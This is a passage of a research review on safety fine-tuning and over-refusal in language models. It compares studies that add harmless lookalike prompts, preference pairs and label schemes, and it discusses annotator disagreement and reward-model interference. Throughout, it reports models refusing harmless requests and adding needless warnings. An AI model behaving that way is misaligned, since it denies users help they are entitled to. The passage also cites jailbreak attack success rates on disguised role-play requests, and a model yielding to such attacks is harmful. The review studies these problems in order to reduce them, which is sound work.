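The cleanest comparison is in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026). Its prompts come from WildJailbreak, whose harmful prompts are jailbreaks that hide a harmful request inside a role-play, a hypothetical or an invented persona. The dataset's harmless prompts, written in the same style, served as the lookalikes.

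The researchers sampled 64 responses to each of 5,000 harmful prompts, using the model they were about to train, and combined the votes of three classifiers to judge whether each response was harmful. They kept the prompts for which some but not all responses were harmful, which left 2,388 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 2,488 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For each of these prompts, they randomly picked one of the model's harmless responses as the training response. For each harmless prompt that resembled a harmful one, they used a response in which the model did not refuse.

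They then trained one copy of each model on half of these harmful prompts. They trained a second copy on the same prompts in the same order, alternating with an equal number of lookalikes, and a control copy on only ordinary harmless prompts. Each table cell gives the figure for the 8B model and then the 3B model. "Hardest half" means the prompts that had most often drawn harmful responses.

| Training data | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Lookalikes refused, WildJailbreak | Lookalikes refused, WildGuardMix | Ordinary prompts refused |
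|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5%, 20.1% | 22.4%, 14.3% | 20.2%, 21.8% | 4.5%, 5.1% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8%, 11.8% | 32.4%, 17.6% | 28.4%, 28.1% | 4.7%, 4.1% |
| Harmful, hardest half | 2.1%, 1.1% | 83.8%, 90.0% | 80.4%, 94.1% | 32.0%, 55.1% |
| Harmful, random half | 3.1%, 0.9% | 78.6%, 91.4% | 74.3%, 92.3% | 35.7%, 43.5% |
| Hardest half and lookalikes | 5.1%, 3.4% | 49.0%, 66.2% | 51.2%, 72.5% | 14.3%, 19.0% |
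| Random half and lookalikes | 7.9%, 6.8% | 30.0%, 52.4% | 39.8%, 54.5% | 16.7%, 13.7% |

Training on about 1,200 harmful prompts was enough to make both models refuse most harmless lookalikes, and the 3B model also refused about half of ordinary prompts. Adding lookalikes to the training data reduced the 8B model's refusals of lookalikes from 74–84% to 30–51%, but raised attack success on WildJailbreak by 3.0 points with the hardest half and 4.8 with the random half. In the 3B model, refusals of lookalikes fell from 90–94% to 52–72%, and attack success rose by 2.3 and 5.9 points, respectively.

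Adding harmless lookalike prompts also roughly halved refusals of ordinary prompts, although the mix contained no ordinary prompts. But no mix brought refusals back down to the original model's level. The lowest 8B refusal rate on ordinary prompts, 14.3%, is three times the original model's rate.

The extra attack success came from disguised requests. On ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, attack success stayed at or near zero in the 8B model with or without lookalikes, and reached at most 1.7% in the 3B model.

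The control rules out further training of this kind as the explanation for the over-refusal. Ordinary prompts raised the 8B model's refusals of lookalikes by 8 to 10 points, compared with about 60 for the hardest harmful prompts. But Gupta and colleagues never mixed ordinary prompts with harmful ones, so the improvement in the mixed runs might come partly from including answered prompts of any kind. They attribute it to the resemblance between lookalikes and jailbreaks, which is plausible but not tested by this design.

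### Which harmful prompts the lookalikes accompany

Half of the examples in both mixed runs are harmful prompts, but the two runs produced quite different trade-offs between attack success and refusals of harmless lookalikes. With the hardest half of the harmful prompts, attack success was about 3 points lower in both models, but refusals of lookalikes were 11 to 19 points higher. Without lookalikes, the choice of harmful prompts made little difference, probably because attack success was already close to zero.

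The easier prompts add little to training. In the easier half of the 8B model's pool, 76% of prompts had drawn a harmful response at most three times in 64. *DataRx* likewise found that a model learns little from refusals to prompts it already refuses. Balancing harmful prompts and lookalikes one to one therefore does not determine how strongly training pushes the model towards refusal.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the random half, which includes easier prompts, teaches the model finer distinctions. A simpler explanation is that the random half pushes the model less strongly towards refusal, so the same number of harmless lookalikes offsets a larger share of that push. Both would explain why the model trained on the random half did better on lookalikes and worse on jailbreaks.

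### Paired counterparts and alarming words

A harmless prompt can resemble a harmful one by sharing its subject or by containing alarming words. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds on a model meant to refuse political persuasion but still answer factual questions about politics. That boundary is a choice for a particular deployment, such as a civics tutor, and many other assistants would have a different one.

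The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 persuasion requests paired with refusals. The version with the most thorough refusal data refused 84.8% of such requests, up from 9.5%. Its unsafe responses on three general harmfulness tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but it also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%. So refusals learned on one political topic spread to harmless questions, such as how to kill a computer process.

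To correct this, the researchers built pairs of harmless and harmful prompts on the same subject. In one pair, the harmless prompt is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in a 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one is a request to argue that the force's enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation. The researchers added about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to the training data and penalised the model for moving away from its original output on them, so these examples mainly preserved answers it already gave.

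The table shows the effect of adding the harmless counterparts to a mix that already contained political refusals and 5,000 general prompts with answers. The test pairs came from a separate set of political prompts.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless side of the pairs, refused | 53.0% → 4.6% | 82.0% → 28.7% |
| Harmful side of the pairs, refused | 90.6% → 87.8% | 85.3% → 81.0% |
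| XSTest safe prompts, refused | 13.2% → 13.2% | 18.0% → 19.2% |
| General harmful prompts, unsafe responses | 18.5% → 18.2% | 45.5% → 44.0% |

The harmless counterparts removed most of the over-refusal near the political boundary, but they also reduced refusal of harmful prompts there by 3 to 4 points. They had no clear effect on XSTest, though results there varied by up to 8 points between two random seeds, which could hide a small effect. The drop in over-refusal on the political pairs was far larger than any variation between seeds. In this study, refusals spread from a narrow topic to many others, but the counterparts reduced over-refusal only near that topic.

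The other kind of harmless prompt, which the paper calls FakeHarm, puts alarming words in innocent settings, such as "shoot" in a competitive game or "targeted killing" in an international relations paper. Adding 11,955 of these prompts sharply reduced refusals on XSTest. However, ten of FakeHarm's 18 types match XSTest's ten types, including double meanings, figures of speech and safe targets. Those ten supply three quarters of FakeHarm's examples, so the model had in effect been trained on the kinds of prompt that XSTest uses.

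The paper is inconsistent about FakeHarm's effect on safety. The text reports fewer unsafe responses than with training on refusals alone, but the caption of the relevant figure reports an increase from near zero. The increase is more plausible, because refusal-only models of this type already gave almost no unsafe responses.

The answers to the 5,000 general prompts also affected refusals. Another model had originally written these answers. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced them with Qwen's own, after checking that none was a refusal, refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% in one mix and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another, while unsafe responses rose modestly. The prompts were almost identical, so the change came from the new answers, but either their source or the check for refusals could explain it.

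### Lookalikes in preference pairs

All of these experiments used single responses. Karaman, Zabir and colleagues (2025), in *POROver*, put lookalikes into preference pairs.

The researchers started with models that SFT had made safe but overcautious, and gave them harmless prompts from OR-Bench's large set. Whenever a model refused, they used its refusal as the rejected response. To find the chosen response, they generated eight alternatives with GPT-4o, removed any refusals with a classifier, and used a reward model to select the most helpful remaining one. For harmful prompts, they used GPT-4o's safest response as chosen and its least safe as rejected, keeping only prompts where a safety classifier scored the two very differently. They then trained the models on both kinds of pairs with DPO.

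| Model | OR-Bench lookalikes answered | OR-Bench harmful prompts without unsafe content | XSTest lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.6% → 82.1% | 98.6% → 97.9% | 89.2% → 90.8% |
| Phi-3-7B | 54.8% → 85.0% | 98.5% → 97.9% | 92.8% → 94.0% |

The loss of safety amounts to four or five prompts out of 655 and could be due to chance. In *POROver*, every rejected refusal was one the model had produced on a prompt it should have answered. In the Arabic study, by contrast, 10,000 rejected refusals on ordinary prompts made little difference. The two studies differ in many other ways, but together they support the prediction that which prompts the rejected refusals respond to matters more than how many there are.

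The harmful pairs were also necessary, because without them safety fell significantly and the model gained little helpfulness. This is expected from the loss when every comparison between a refusal and an answer favours the answer. With the loosest rule for admitting harmful pairs, the model stayed safe but kept refusing harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Intermediate settings gave similar results, so the balance does not seem to need precise adjustment. The rule changes both the number of harmful pairs and how sharply their responses differ, so the experiment does not identify the best ratio of harmful to harmless pairs.

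Karaman and colleagues also conclude that the method preserves resistance to jailbreaks, which they tested with three kinds of attack on 100 harmful requests. However, across five combinations of student and teacher models, the attack success rate rose in 11 of the 15 comparisons and stayed the same in the other four. Each rise was at most 6 points and could be noise on its own, but together they suggest that the method does weaken resistance slightly.

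### The model that writes the responses

The same study shows that the choice of teacher, the model that writes the training responses, can change over-refusal as much as the choice of prompts. With 2,000 harmful prompts and GPT-3.5's responses in the SFT data, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 11.1% of OR-Bench's lookalikes. With 20,000 harmful prompts and GPT-4o's responses, it answered 57.6% and was about equally safe. The two datasets differ in size as well as teacher. But training on more refusals usually increases over-refusal, so the teacher's effect is probably larger than this comparison shows.

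After training on 2,000 examples from GPT-3.5, Phi-3-7B answered 70% of XSTest's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. After training on 2,000 from GPT-4o, it answered about 91%. However, with this many examples, GPT-4o's responses also gave less protection. On a set of 178 hateful instructions, the corresponding Llama models gave unsafe responses to 5–7% after training on GPT-4o's responses and to none after training on GPT-3.5's.

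One reason may be that GPT-4o gave more help than the other teacher, GPT-3.5, in response to the same prompts. GPT-4o's responses averaged 172 to 197 words, depending on how the researchers selected them, while GPT-3.5's averaged 60. When asked for a senator's home address, both declined, but GPT-3.5 suggested the official website and GPT-4o listed the senator's public offices. Some of the supposedly harmful prompts are also harmless. For example, GPT-4o answered a request for an opinion of the actress Jennifer Lawrence with a full career summary. Using a more capable teacher can therefore add examples of answered prompts that only look harmful to a dataset, even if nobody planned to include them.

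The choice of teacher, the model that writes the training responses, affects refusal even when the training prompts are unrelated to safety. Karaman and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 general instructions with no safety examples. With GPT-3's original answers, the trained model avoided unsafe content on 60% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts and answered 98% of the harmless lookalikes. With GPT-4o's answers, both figures were 92%. With answers selected by the same method from Llama-3-70B, a teacher more prone to over-refusal, they were 89% and 87%. Researchers testing the effect of adding lookalikes should therefore keep the responses to ordinary prompts fixed.

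### Lookalikes answered with caution

*POROver*'s preference pairs favoured the most helpful answer to a harmless prompt that resembled a harmful one. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) paired such prompts with more guarded responses. Each response names a safe and an unsafe reading of the prompt, answers the safe one in detail, explains the concern about the unsafe one and ends with a reminder to be careful.

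The dataset has about 16,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, across 44 categories of harm. One language model wrote prompts meant to provoke refusals, and another criticised them. A prompt was kept only if at least one model in a pool refused it and a further check found it harmless. Human annotators then selected the 1,100 prompts that form the test set.

The researchers fine-tuned base models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 examples from *FalseReject*. For ordinary models, the general examples came from Tulu 3, a broad collection of instructions. For reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, they came from OpenThoughts, a collection of worked reasoning. The table shows the share of responses that counted as acceptable, first for models trained without the lookalikes and then for models trained with them. AdvBench and SORRY-Bench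 contain harmful prompts, and the other two sets contain lookalikes.

| Model and type | AdvBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | *FalseReject* test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 100% → 100% | 94.7% → 95.6% | 44.6% → 64.7% | 57.4% → 98.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary | 100% → 100% | 91.8% → 94.7% | 53.3% → 77.5% | 65.5% → 99.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 17.1% → 100% | 32.9% → 97.8% | 98.3% → 100% | 97.3% → 100% |
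| Qwen-2.5-7B, reasoning | 32.3% → 100% | 44.4% → 96.7% | 97.8% → 99.9% | 96.7% → 100% |

The ordinary models were already safe but too cautious, and adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones made them more willing to answer. The reasoning models initially answered nearly all such prompts but also most harmful ones, and the same kind of data made them far safer. None of the added prompts was meant to be harmful, so the models must have learned caution from the responses to them.

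The scoring makes the large apparent improvement on both harmful and harmless prompts hard to interpret. A response that voices concern, avoids harmful content and still engages with the request counts as acceptable for either kind of prompt. A model that gave this guarded response to every sensitive prompt would score close to 100% in every column without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, and the training responses are guarded in this way. To rule this out, one would need the shares of full answers, guarded answers and refusals for each kind of prompt.

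A uniformly guarded model might still suit some developers, because it gives users with harmless questions more than a refusal would and it avoids harmful detail. But it would also add safety warnings to its answers to those harmless questions, a drawback that the acceptable-response rate does not measure.

### Separating the prompts before teaching refusal

These methods all rely on the model to learn how lookalikes differ from harmful prompts without being taught the difference directly. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* trains that distinction explicitly, before the model learns to refuse. To study the spill-over of refusals described in the first section, the paper measures the similarity between two prompts $x$ and $x'$ with a matrix $K(x',x)$, which describes how a training step on $x$ changes the model's first output token on $x'$. For 25 harmful prompts and 25 lookalikes, the average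 similarity was high and stayed roughly constant throughout safety training. So ordinary SFT taught the model to refuse without making the two groups less similar by this measure.

The added stage, called DCR, uses 250 lookalikes from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts from HH-RLHF, with no responses. It adjusts the model so that its internal representations of the two groups move apart at one middle layer, pushing hardest on the pairs that are most alike, and keeps all later layers fixed. Standard SFT follows, with 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals of other harmful prompts. The mathematical argument for DCR is a bound,

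$$\lVert K(x',x)\rVert \le c\,h_{x'}^{\top}Q\,h_x+\varepsilon$$

where $h_x$ and $h_{x'}$ are the representations of the two prompts at the chosen layer, $Q$ is a matrix that weights their features, $c$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is a small error. Moving the representations apart lowers the right-hand side. The paper concludes that this must reduce the spill-over, but lowering an upper limit does not guarantee that the quantity beneath it falls. The argument makes the method reasonable, and the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

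The paper reports that DCR reduces over-refusal on several benchmarks while keeping the safety gained from SFT, with little loss of general ability. It also compares DCR with adding XSTest's harmless prompts to the SFT data. This comparison helps show whether those prompts work better as a contrast with harmful ones or as examples to answer, but it isn't fully matched, since DCR also uses 500 harmful prompts that the alternative lacks. Because both methods train on XSTest's prompts, only the other benchmarks can show whether either method generalises.

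### Whether lookalikes improve the trade-off

In most of these studies, adding lookalikes greatly reduced over-refusal and lowered safety scores by a few points, which is a favourable trade-off. Gupta and colleagues call their mixed models strictly better than those trained on harmful prompts alone, but attacks succeeded more often against the mixed models, so neither group is better on both measures.

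A harder test compares the mixed models with a cruder way of reducing caution, which is to send each request at random to either the original model or the model trained only on harmful prompts. Changing the proportions could produce any pair of attack success rate and refusal rate on lookalikes that lies on a straight line between the two models, without any new ability to tell prompts apart. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate that random routing would produce at the mixed model's refusal rate on lookalikes, followed by the mixed model's actual attack success rate.

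| Model and harmful half | WildJailbreak | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, hardest | 7.4%, 5.1% | 1.7%, 2.9% |
| 8B, random | 10.4%, 7.9% | 2.4%, 4.4% |
| 3B, hardest | 7.1%, 3.4% | 1.9%, 1.8% |
| 3B, random | 10.6%, 6.8% | 3.5%, 3.8% |

On WildJailbreak, the source of the training prompts, the mixed models beat random routing every time. On WildGuardMix, the mixed 3B models did about as well as random routing, and the mixed 8B models did worse. The 8B model trained on the random half and lookalikes was worse than the original on both measures there, with attack success of 4.4% against 3.2% and refusals of 39.8% against 20.2%. The differences in attack success are only a point or two and come from single training runs, so they are weak evidence of harm. But the results don't suggest that the models got better at separating harmful from harmless prompts outside the training source.

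Even beating the line does not prove that a model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones better, because training on harmful prompts alone and stopping early might do as well, as it did for one Qwen model in the previous section. Gupta and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every 50 prompts, so they could plot this comparison, but they report only one checkpoint per run.

*POROver* comes closest to reducing over-refusal without a tradeoff. It lowered over-refusal on OR-Bench by 24 to 30 points, with almost no change in responses to direct harmful requests. Its models were severely overcautious at the start, as were those in the other studies that cut refusals most. A model that already answers most harmless prompts resembling harmful ones has less room to improve.

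The value of the trade also depends on how often the model receives each kind of prompt. Suppose the 8B model receives 10,000 lookalikes and 100 jailbreak attempts like those in WildJailbreak. Adding lookalikes to the hardest half would prevent about 3,500 needless refusals and allow three additional harmful responses. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what those three responses contain.

### How far the gains transfer

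Most of the studies test their models both on prompts from the same source as the training lookalikes and on prompts from other sources. Initial failure rates differ, so the table shows what share of the original failures on lookalikes disappeared. Zhang and colleagues count only outright refusals as failures.

| Study and model | Same source as training | Another source |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, random half | 62% (WildJailbreak) | 46% (WildGuardMix) |
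| López-Ávila and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, paired counterparts | 91% (political pairs) | 0% (XSTest) |
| Karaman and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 58% (OR-Bench) | 15% (XSTest) |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 97% (*FalseReject*) | 36% (OR-Bench-Hard) |

Gains carried over best between two sets of jailbreak-style prompts and not at all from political questions to XSTest. Karaman and colleagues attribute their small gain on XSTest to a ceiling, since the model already answered 89% of the prompts. A ceiling limits the gain in percentage points, but it doesn't explain why the method removed only about a seventh of the refusals on XSTest and over half on the other test. However, the XSTest fraction is imprecise because it represents only four of 27 refusals.

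None of these studies leaves a whole topic out of an otherwise broad set of lookalikes, which would directly test whether the benefit transfers to unseen topics. The political study comes closest because it trains on one topic and tests on many. López-Ávila and colleagues also built a dataset on religion with the same method but ran no experiments on it. Without such a test, it is safer for developers to assume that lookalikes mainly help with requests like those in the training set, and to check each sensitive subject separately.

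### Separating type from quantity

The evidence that lookalikes reduce over-refusal is strong. The evidence that they do so better than the same number of ordinary prompts is mostly indirect. Ordinary instructions did not prevent over-refusal in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, even when they outnumbered safety examples ten to one. But the direct comparisons all change something else as well:

- Gupta and colleagues' mixed models train on twice as many prompts as those trained only on harmful ones, and no mix uses ordinary prompts instead of lookalikes.
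- FakeHarm did better than general prompts with answers, but it had 11,955 examples against 5,000, and another model had written the general answers.
- *FalseReject* adds 1,300 examples to the baseline without replacing any, and it introduces new prompts and a new style of response at the same time.

An experiment to settle this could keep the harmful prompts and refusals fixed and add the same number of ordinary prompts, prompts with alarming words, or harmless counterparts of the harmful prompts. All three versions would use the model's own checked answers and the same number of training steps. Testing each prompt type with both plain and guarded responses would also show how much of *FalseReject*'s effect comes from its prompts.

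## Experiments with conflicting labels and mixed objectives

In the experiments with lookalikes, researchers usually made the training data favour answering harmless prompts. Ordinary preference data are less consistent and can contain conflicting pairs. How a developer should handle a conflict depends on its cause.

### Mistakes, instructions and values

Suppose two annotators compare a refusal with an answer to the lock-picking question from the first section, and they pick different responses. One may have misread the task. They may have had different instructions, or read the same vague instruction differently. Or both may have understood the task but disagree about whether a model should explain lock-picking to a stranger.

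*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* recommends a different remedy for each cause of annotator disagreement: better training and checks for mistakes, clearer wording for ambiguous instructions, and deliberation where annotators hold different values. The usual practice, a majority vote, can cancel out random mistakes, but it leaves ambiguous instructions in place and discards the minority's view in disputes over values. The causes also overlap. For example, a ban on "offensive language" doesn't specify whether a teacher may quote it, and clarifying the rule requires a value judgement.

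Some mistakes may come from how annotators read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that they tend to skip the later part of a response, especially one they go on to reject. They could therefore miss the answer in a response that opens with an apology. However, the study found no link between reading less and disagreeing more.

An annotator may also have no real preference and choose only because the task requires a choice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists low test-retest reliability as a sign of this, so a developer can check for it by showing an annotator the same pair twice.

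People do not always agree on what counts as a refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three of its authors labelled responses to XSTest's 450 prompts and disagreed on about 11% of them. The disputed responses included requests for clarification and answers that corrected the question's premise. In *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), annotators sorted refusals into 13 categories and agreed unanimously on only 27%, although the sample deliberately included many unusual cases. Such disagreement makes any count of the refusals in a dataset uncertain.

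### How often refusals divide annotators

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how often annotators disagree because one response is a refusal. They used MultiPref, which has 10,000 response pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. Excluding pairs with only ties and slight preferences, annotators disagreed on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair.

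| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| One response is longer or more detailed | 38% | 44% |

One disputed prompt asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refused, and the other called the question fascinating and answered it.

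Disagreements between complying and refusing thus make up roughly 2% of all pairs in MultiPref and 1% in HelpSteer2. Most pairs in a general dataset contain no refusal, so these low figures do not show that annotators usually agree about refusals. Calculating how often they disagree when a refusal is compared with an answer would also require the number of such pairs in the whole dataset. Refusals were much more common among the prompts predicted to be most divisive. The researchers trained a model to predict which prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, would divide people most, and 21 of the top 50 involved a choice between complying and refusing.

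The theory section predicted that split votes on a prompt would shrink the gap between the two responses' scores. Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on 500 new pairs from each dataset. On pairs where annotators agreed, a model trained on MultiPref's majority votes gave the preferred response an average win probability of 79%, and one trained on every individual vote gave it 67%. But the gaps were about as large on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, and using small gaps to identify the disputed pairs worked slightly worse than chance for both models. The models had apparently learned that people often disagree without learning which requests they disagree about.

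A reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each response, instead of a single score, was somewhat better at detecting disputed pairs. It scored 0.62 on MultiPref, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was just as accurate at predicting which response people preferred. A developer could use such a model to flag disputed pairs for review.

Replacing the annotators with a model judge hides their disagreement without resolving it. On disputed pairs built from HH-RLHF's harmlessness prompts, a judge with a general-purpose prompt chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%, and called the rest ties. A dataset labelled this way would look more consistent and would favour complying over refusing.

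### Reward models trained on one objective or both

The two parts of HH-RLHF conflict because their annotators followed different instructions. Tanwar and Atanasova studied what happens when a single reward model learns from both. They trained six base models (three sizes each of SmolLM2 and GPT-2) on the helpfulness part, the harmlessness part, and both together, with three random seeds for each combination. This produced the 54 reward models mentioned in the theory section.

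They tested the models on pairs of responses from several benchmarks, including XSTest. In 154 of the XSTest pairs, the models should score the refusal higher. In the other 250, the prompt is harmless but resembles a harmful one, so the models should score the answer higher. The table shows how often the models scored the right response higher, averaged over all sizes and seeds.

| Training data | Refusal is right | Answer is right | Average of the two |
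|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

The harmlessness-only models preferred a refusal on nearly every prompt, harmful or not, while the helpfulness-only models nearly always preferred an answer. Always choosing one or the other would average 50%, so neither group was much good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Models trained on both kinds of data were considerably better at it.

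Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise a different comparison, in which the mixed models often do worse than the specialists. To measure the loss, they define *behavioural retention*. It takes all the test pairs that at least one of the two specialists gets right, and gives the share of these that the mixed model also gets right:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{|C_{\text{both}}\cap(C_{\text{help}}\cup C_{\text{harm}})|}{|C_{\text{help}}\cup C_{\text{harm}}|}$$

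Each $C$ is the set of pairs that one model scores correctly. Retention averaged 0.62 on harmlessness tests and 0.57 on helpfulness tests. On XSTest, it was 0.86 for prompts that should be refused and 0.68 for prompts that should be answered.

This measure exaggerates the loss on refusals. If one specialist almost always prefers the refusal and the other almost always prefers the answer, one of them will be right about nearly every pair, even if neither can recognise a harmful request. Retention then measures only the mixed model's accuracy, and the XSTest figures are close to the accuracies in the table.

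Accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs is better evidence of interference. Each specialist was tested on its own part and the mixed model on both, so without interference the mixed model should score about as well as the specialists.

| Model | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
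| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% |

The smallest SmolLM2 model lost about 6 points from learning both objectives, and the largest lost about 1. The three GPT-2 models lost between 3 and 6 points, with no clear trend by size. All of these models are very small by current standards, and the SmolLM2 results suggest that much of the interference could disappear in larger ones.

Increasing model size helped less with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Between the smallest and largest mixed SmolLM2 models, accuracy on XSTest rose from 70% to 98% on prompts that should be refused, but only from 66% to 68% on prompts that should be answered. HH-RLHF's helpfulness conversations may contain too few harmless lookalikes for any model to learn from.

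The mixed models' scores were also closer to zero than the specialists' (see the theory section). This doesn't prove that the gaps between scores are smaller, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores. If the gaps are smaller too, the reward model will have less influence in reinforcement learning. With $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds of the better response by about 55 in the ideal case, while a gap of 0.2 multiplies them by only about 7.

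The study compares only the two parts of the data and their combination, so it does not show the effect of changing their proportions. The researchers also did not train a language model with any of these reward models. A reward model that prefers refusals on 94% of lookalikes would push a language model towards refusing them, but the refusal rate would also depend on the starting model and the length of training.

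### Neurons that serve both objectives

To see why the objectives interfere, Tanwar and Atanasova identified the neurons most active on helpfulness data and those most active on harmlessness data. The two sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons picked at random from the same layers.

They then switched off groups of neurons in the mixed models. Switching off the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off neurons tied to only one objective lowered accuracy by about a point at most. The shared neurons clearly matter, but this result alone does not show that the objectives compete for them.

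To test whether the objectives compete, the researchers also copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed model and checked whether the two copies changed its accuracy in the same direction. A score of 1 means they always did, and −1 means they never did. On harmlessness tests, the shared neurons scored −0.50 and randomly chosen neurons scored 0.38. On helpfulness tests, the scores were −0.04 and 0.09. These results are reasonable evidence that the objectives pull the same neurons in opposite directions on harmlessness tests, but little evidence that they do so on helpfulness tests.

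Tanwar and Atanasova also argue that neurons serving one objective suppress the other. When they switched off the harmlessness neurons in the harmlessness-only models, accuracy on XSTest fell 27 points from 99% on pairs where refusal is right and rose 27 points from 6% on pairs where answering is right. But both changes moved accuracy towards 50%, the score for guessing, and general damage to the models would do the same. Accuracy also moved towards 50% on both kinds of pair when they switched off the helpfulness neurons in the helpfulness-only models.

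### The same pairs under different labels

The two parts of HH-RLHF differ in their prompts and responses as well as their labels. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) kept the pairs fixed and changed only which response was labeled better.

Their method, Symbolic Preference Labeling, splits the judgement into small questions. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, assigns each prompt a topic and answers five yes-or-no questions about the prompt, such as whether it asks for a specific method or is for a work of fiction. The model answers four more about each response, such as whether the response mainly refuses. Eight fixed rules then turn the topic and answers into a verdict on each response. In the table, "stated purpose" means the prompt has an educational, historical or fictional framing.

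| Prompt | Response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday topic | Gives real information | Helpful compliance |
| Everyday topic | Refuses | Unjustified refusal |
| Sensitive topic, asks for a method or steps | Gives real information | Harmful compliance |
| Sensitive topic, asks for a method or steps | Refuses | Justified refusal |
| Sensitive topic, stated purpose, no method or steps | Gives real information | Helpful compliance |
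| Sensitive topic, stated purpose, no method or steps | Refuses | Unjustified refusal |
| Self-harm, unless the previous two rows apply | Refuses and points to help | Justified refusal |
| Any | Neither refuses nor informs | Partial compliance |

The verdicts have a fixed order, from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal, harmful compliance. The response with the better verdict wins the pair. If the verdicts are equal or no rule applies to a response, the method discards the pair. One prompt asked for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by lawyers. The response that discussed them was judged helpful compliance, so it won over the one that declined, which was judged an unjustified refusal.

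The two sets of labels differ in how Llama classified the prompts. For the original labels, it classified each prompt together with one response at a time, and in 291 of 481 pairs it gave the same prompt different attributes for the two responses. It could classify a request as safe when paired with an answer and as dangerous when paired with a refusal. Both responses then counted as appropriate, and the rules preferred the answer because they rank helpful compliance above justified refusal. For the new labels, Llama classified each prompt once, without a response, and the rules used that classification for both responses. This left 465 usable pairs, 65 of which had the opposite label from before.

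Lyu and Rahmani then used DPO to train Gemma-4-12B on each set of labels, with five random seeds. In a further comparison, they used the same Llama model as an ordinary judge, which received the rules in words and gave a verdict on each response directly. Its verdicts produced a preference in 443 of the pairs, and 93 of these preferences were the opposite of the new label. They tested the trained models on OR-Bench's harmless and toxic prompts.

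| Training labels | Pairs | Benign refusal rate | Toxic prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| Original labels | 465 | 43.8% | 84.7% |
| New labels | 465 | 40.8% | 85.0% |
| Judge's labels | 443 | 45.6% | 84.8% |
| New labels | 443 | 40.5% | 85.0% |

The new labels lowered the refusal rate on benign prompts by 2.99 points compared with the original labels (95% interval 1.8 to 4.2) and by 5.11 points compared with the judge's labels (4.7 to 5.5). Refusals of toxic prompts differed by 0.24 points in both comparisons, which could be chance. Intervals that account for the choice of test prompts as well as the random seed include differences of up to about one point.

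Surprisingly, the model trained on the new labels refused fewer harmless prompts than the one trained on the original labels, even though the new labels favoured refusals more often. All 465 pairs compare a refusal with a response that does not refuse. Refusals won about 6% of the pairs under the original labels and 19% under the new ones, and the paper's counts imply that at least 62 of the 65 reversals changed the winner to the refusal. Similarly, the judge's labels led to more refusals than the new labels did, although at least 420 of the judge's 443 labels favoured an answer over a refusal, compared with 359 of the new labels.

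Anyone predicting the result from how often refusals win would therefore have been wrong. One possible explanation is that when answers win almost everywhere, the model only has to make the rejected refusals less likely, as may have happened in the Arabic study. In 346 of the pairs, the response that lost under the new labels came from a model told to be extremely cautious, so its wording may have been easy to recognise. When refusals win on some kinds of request, the model has to learn which kinds. None of the training runs tests this explanation.

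### What the recorded rules leave unsettled

Because the method stores every attribute and rule, anyone can trace a label back to the decision that produced it, but that decision may still be wrong. Lyu and Rahmani compared Llama's attributes for 200 prompts with the most common answer from six human raters. Llama matched the raters on 94% of usable items for whether the prompt asks for a method, but on only 76% for whether it asks for explicit steps. It marked 43 prompts as asking for steps when the most common human answer was no, and it never made the opposite error. Nobody checked the response attributes or the final labels against human raters.

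Llama also refused to label eight of the 200 prompts. All eight were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, so a dataset built this way could lose many of its examples on one of the most sensitive topics.

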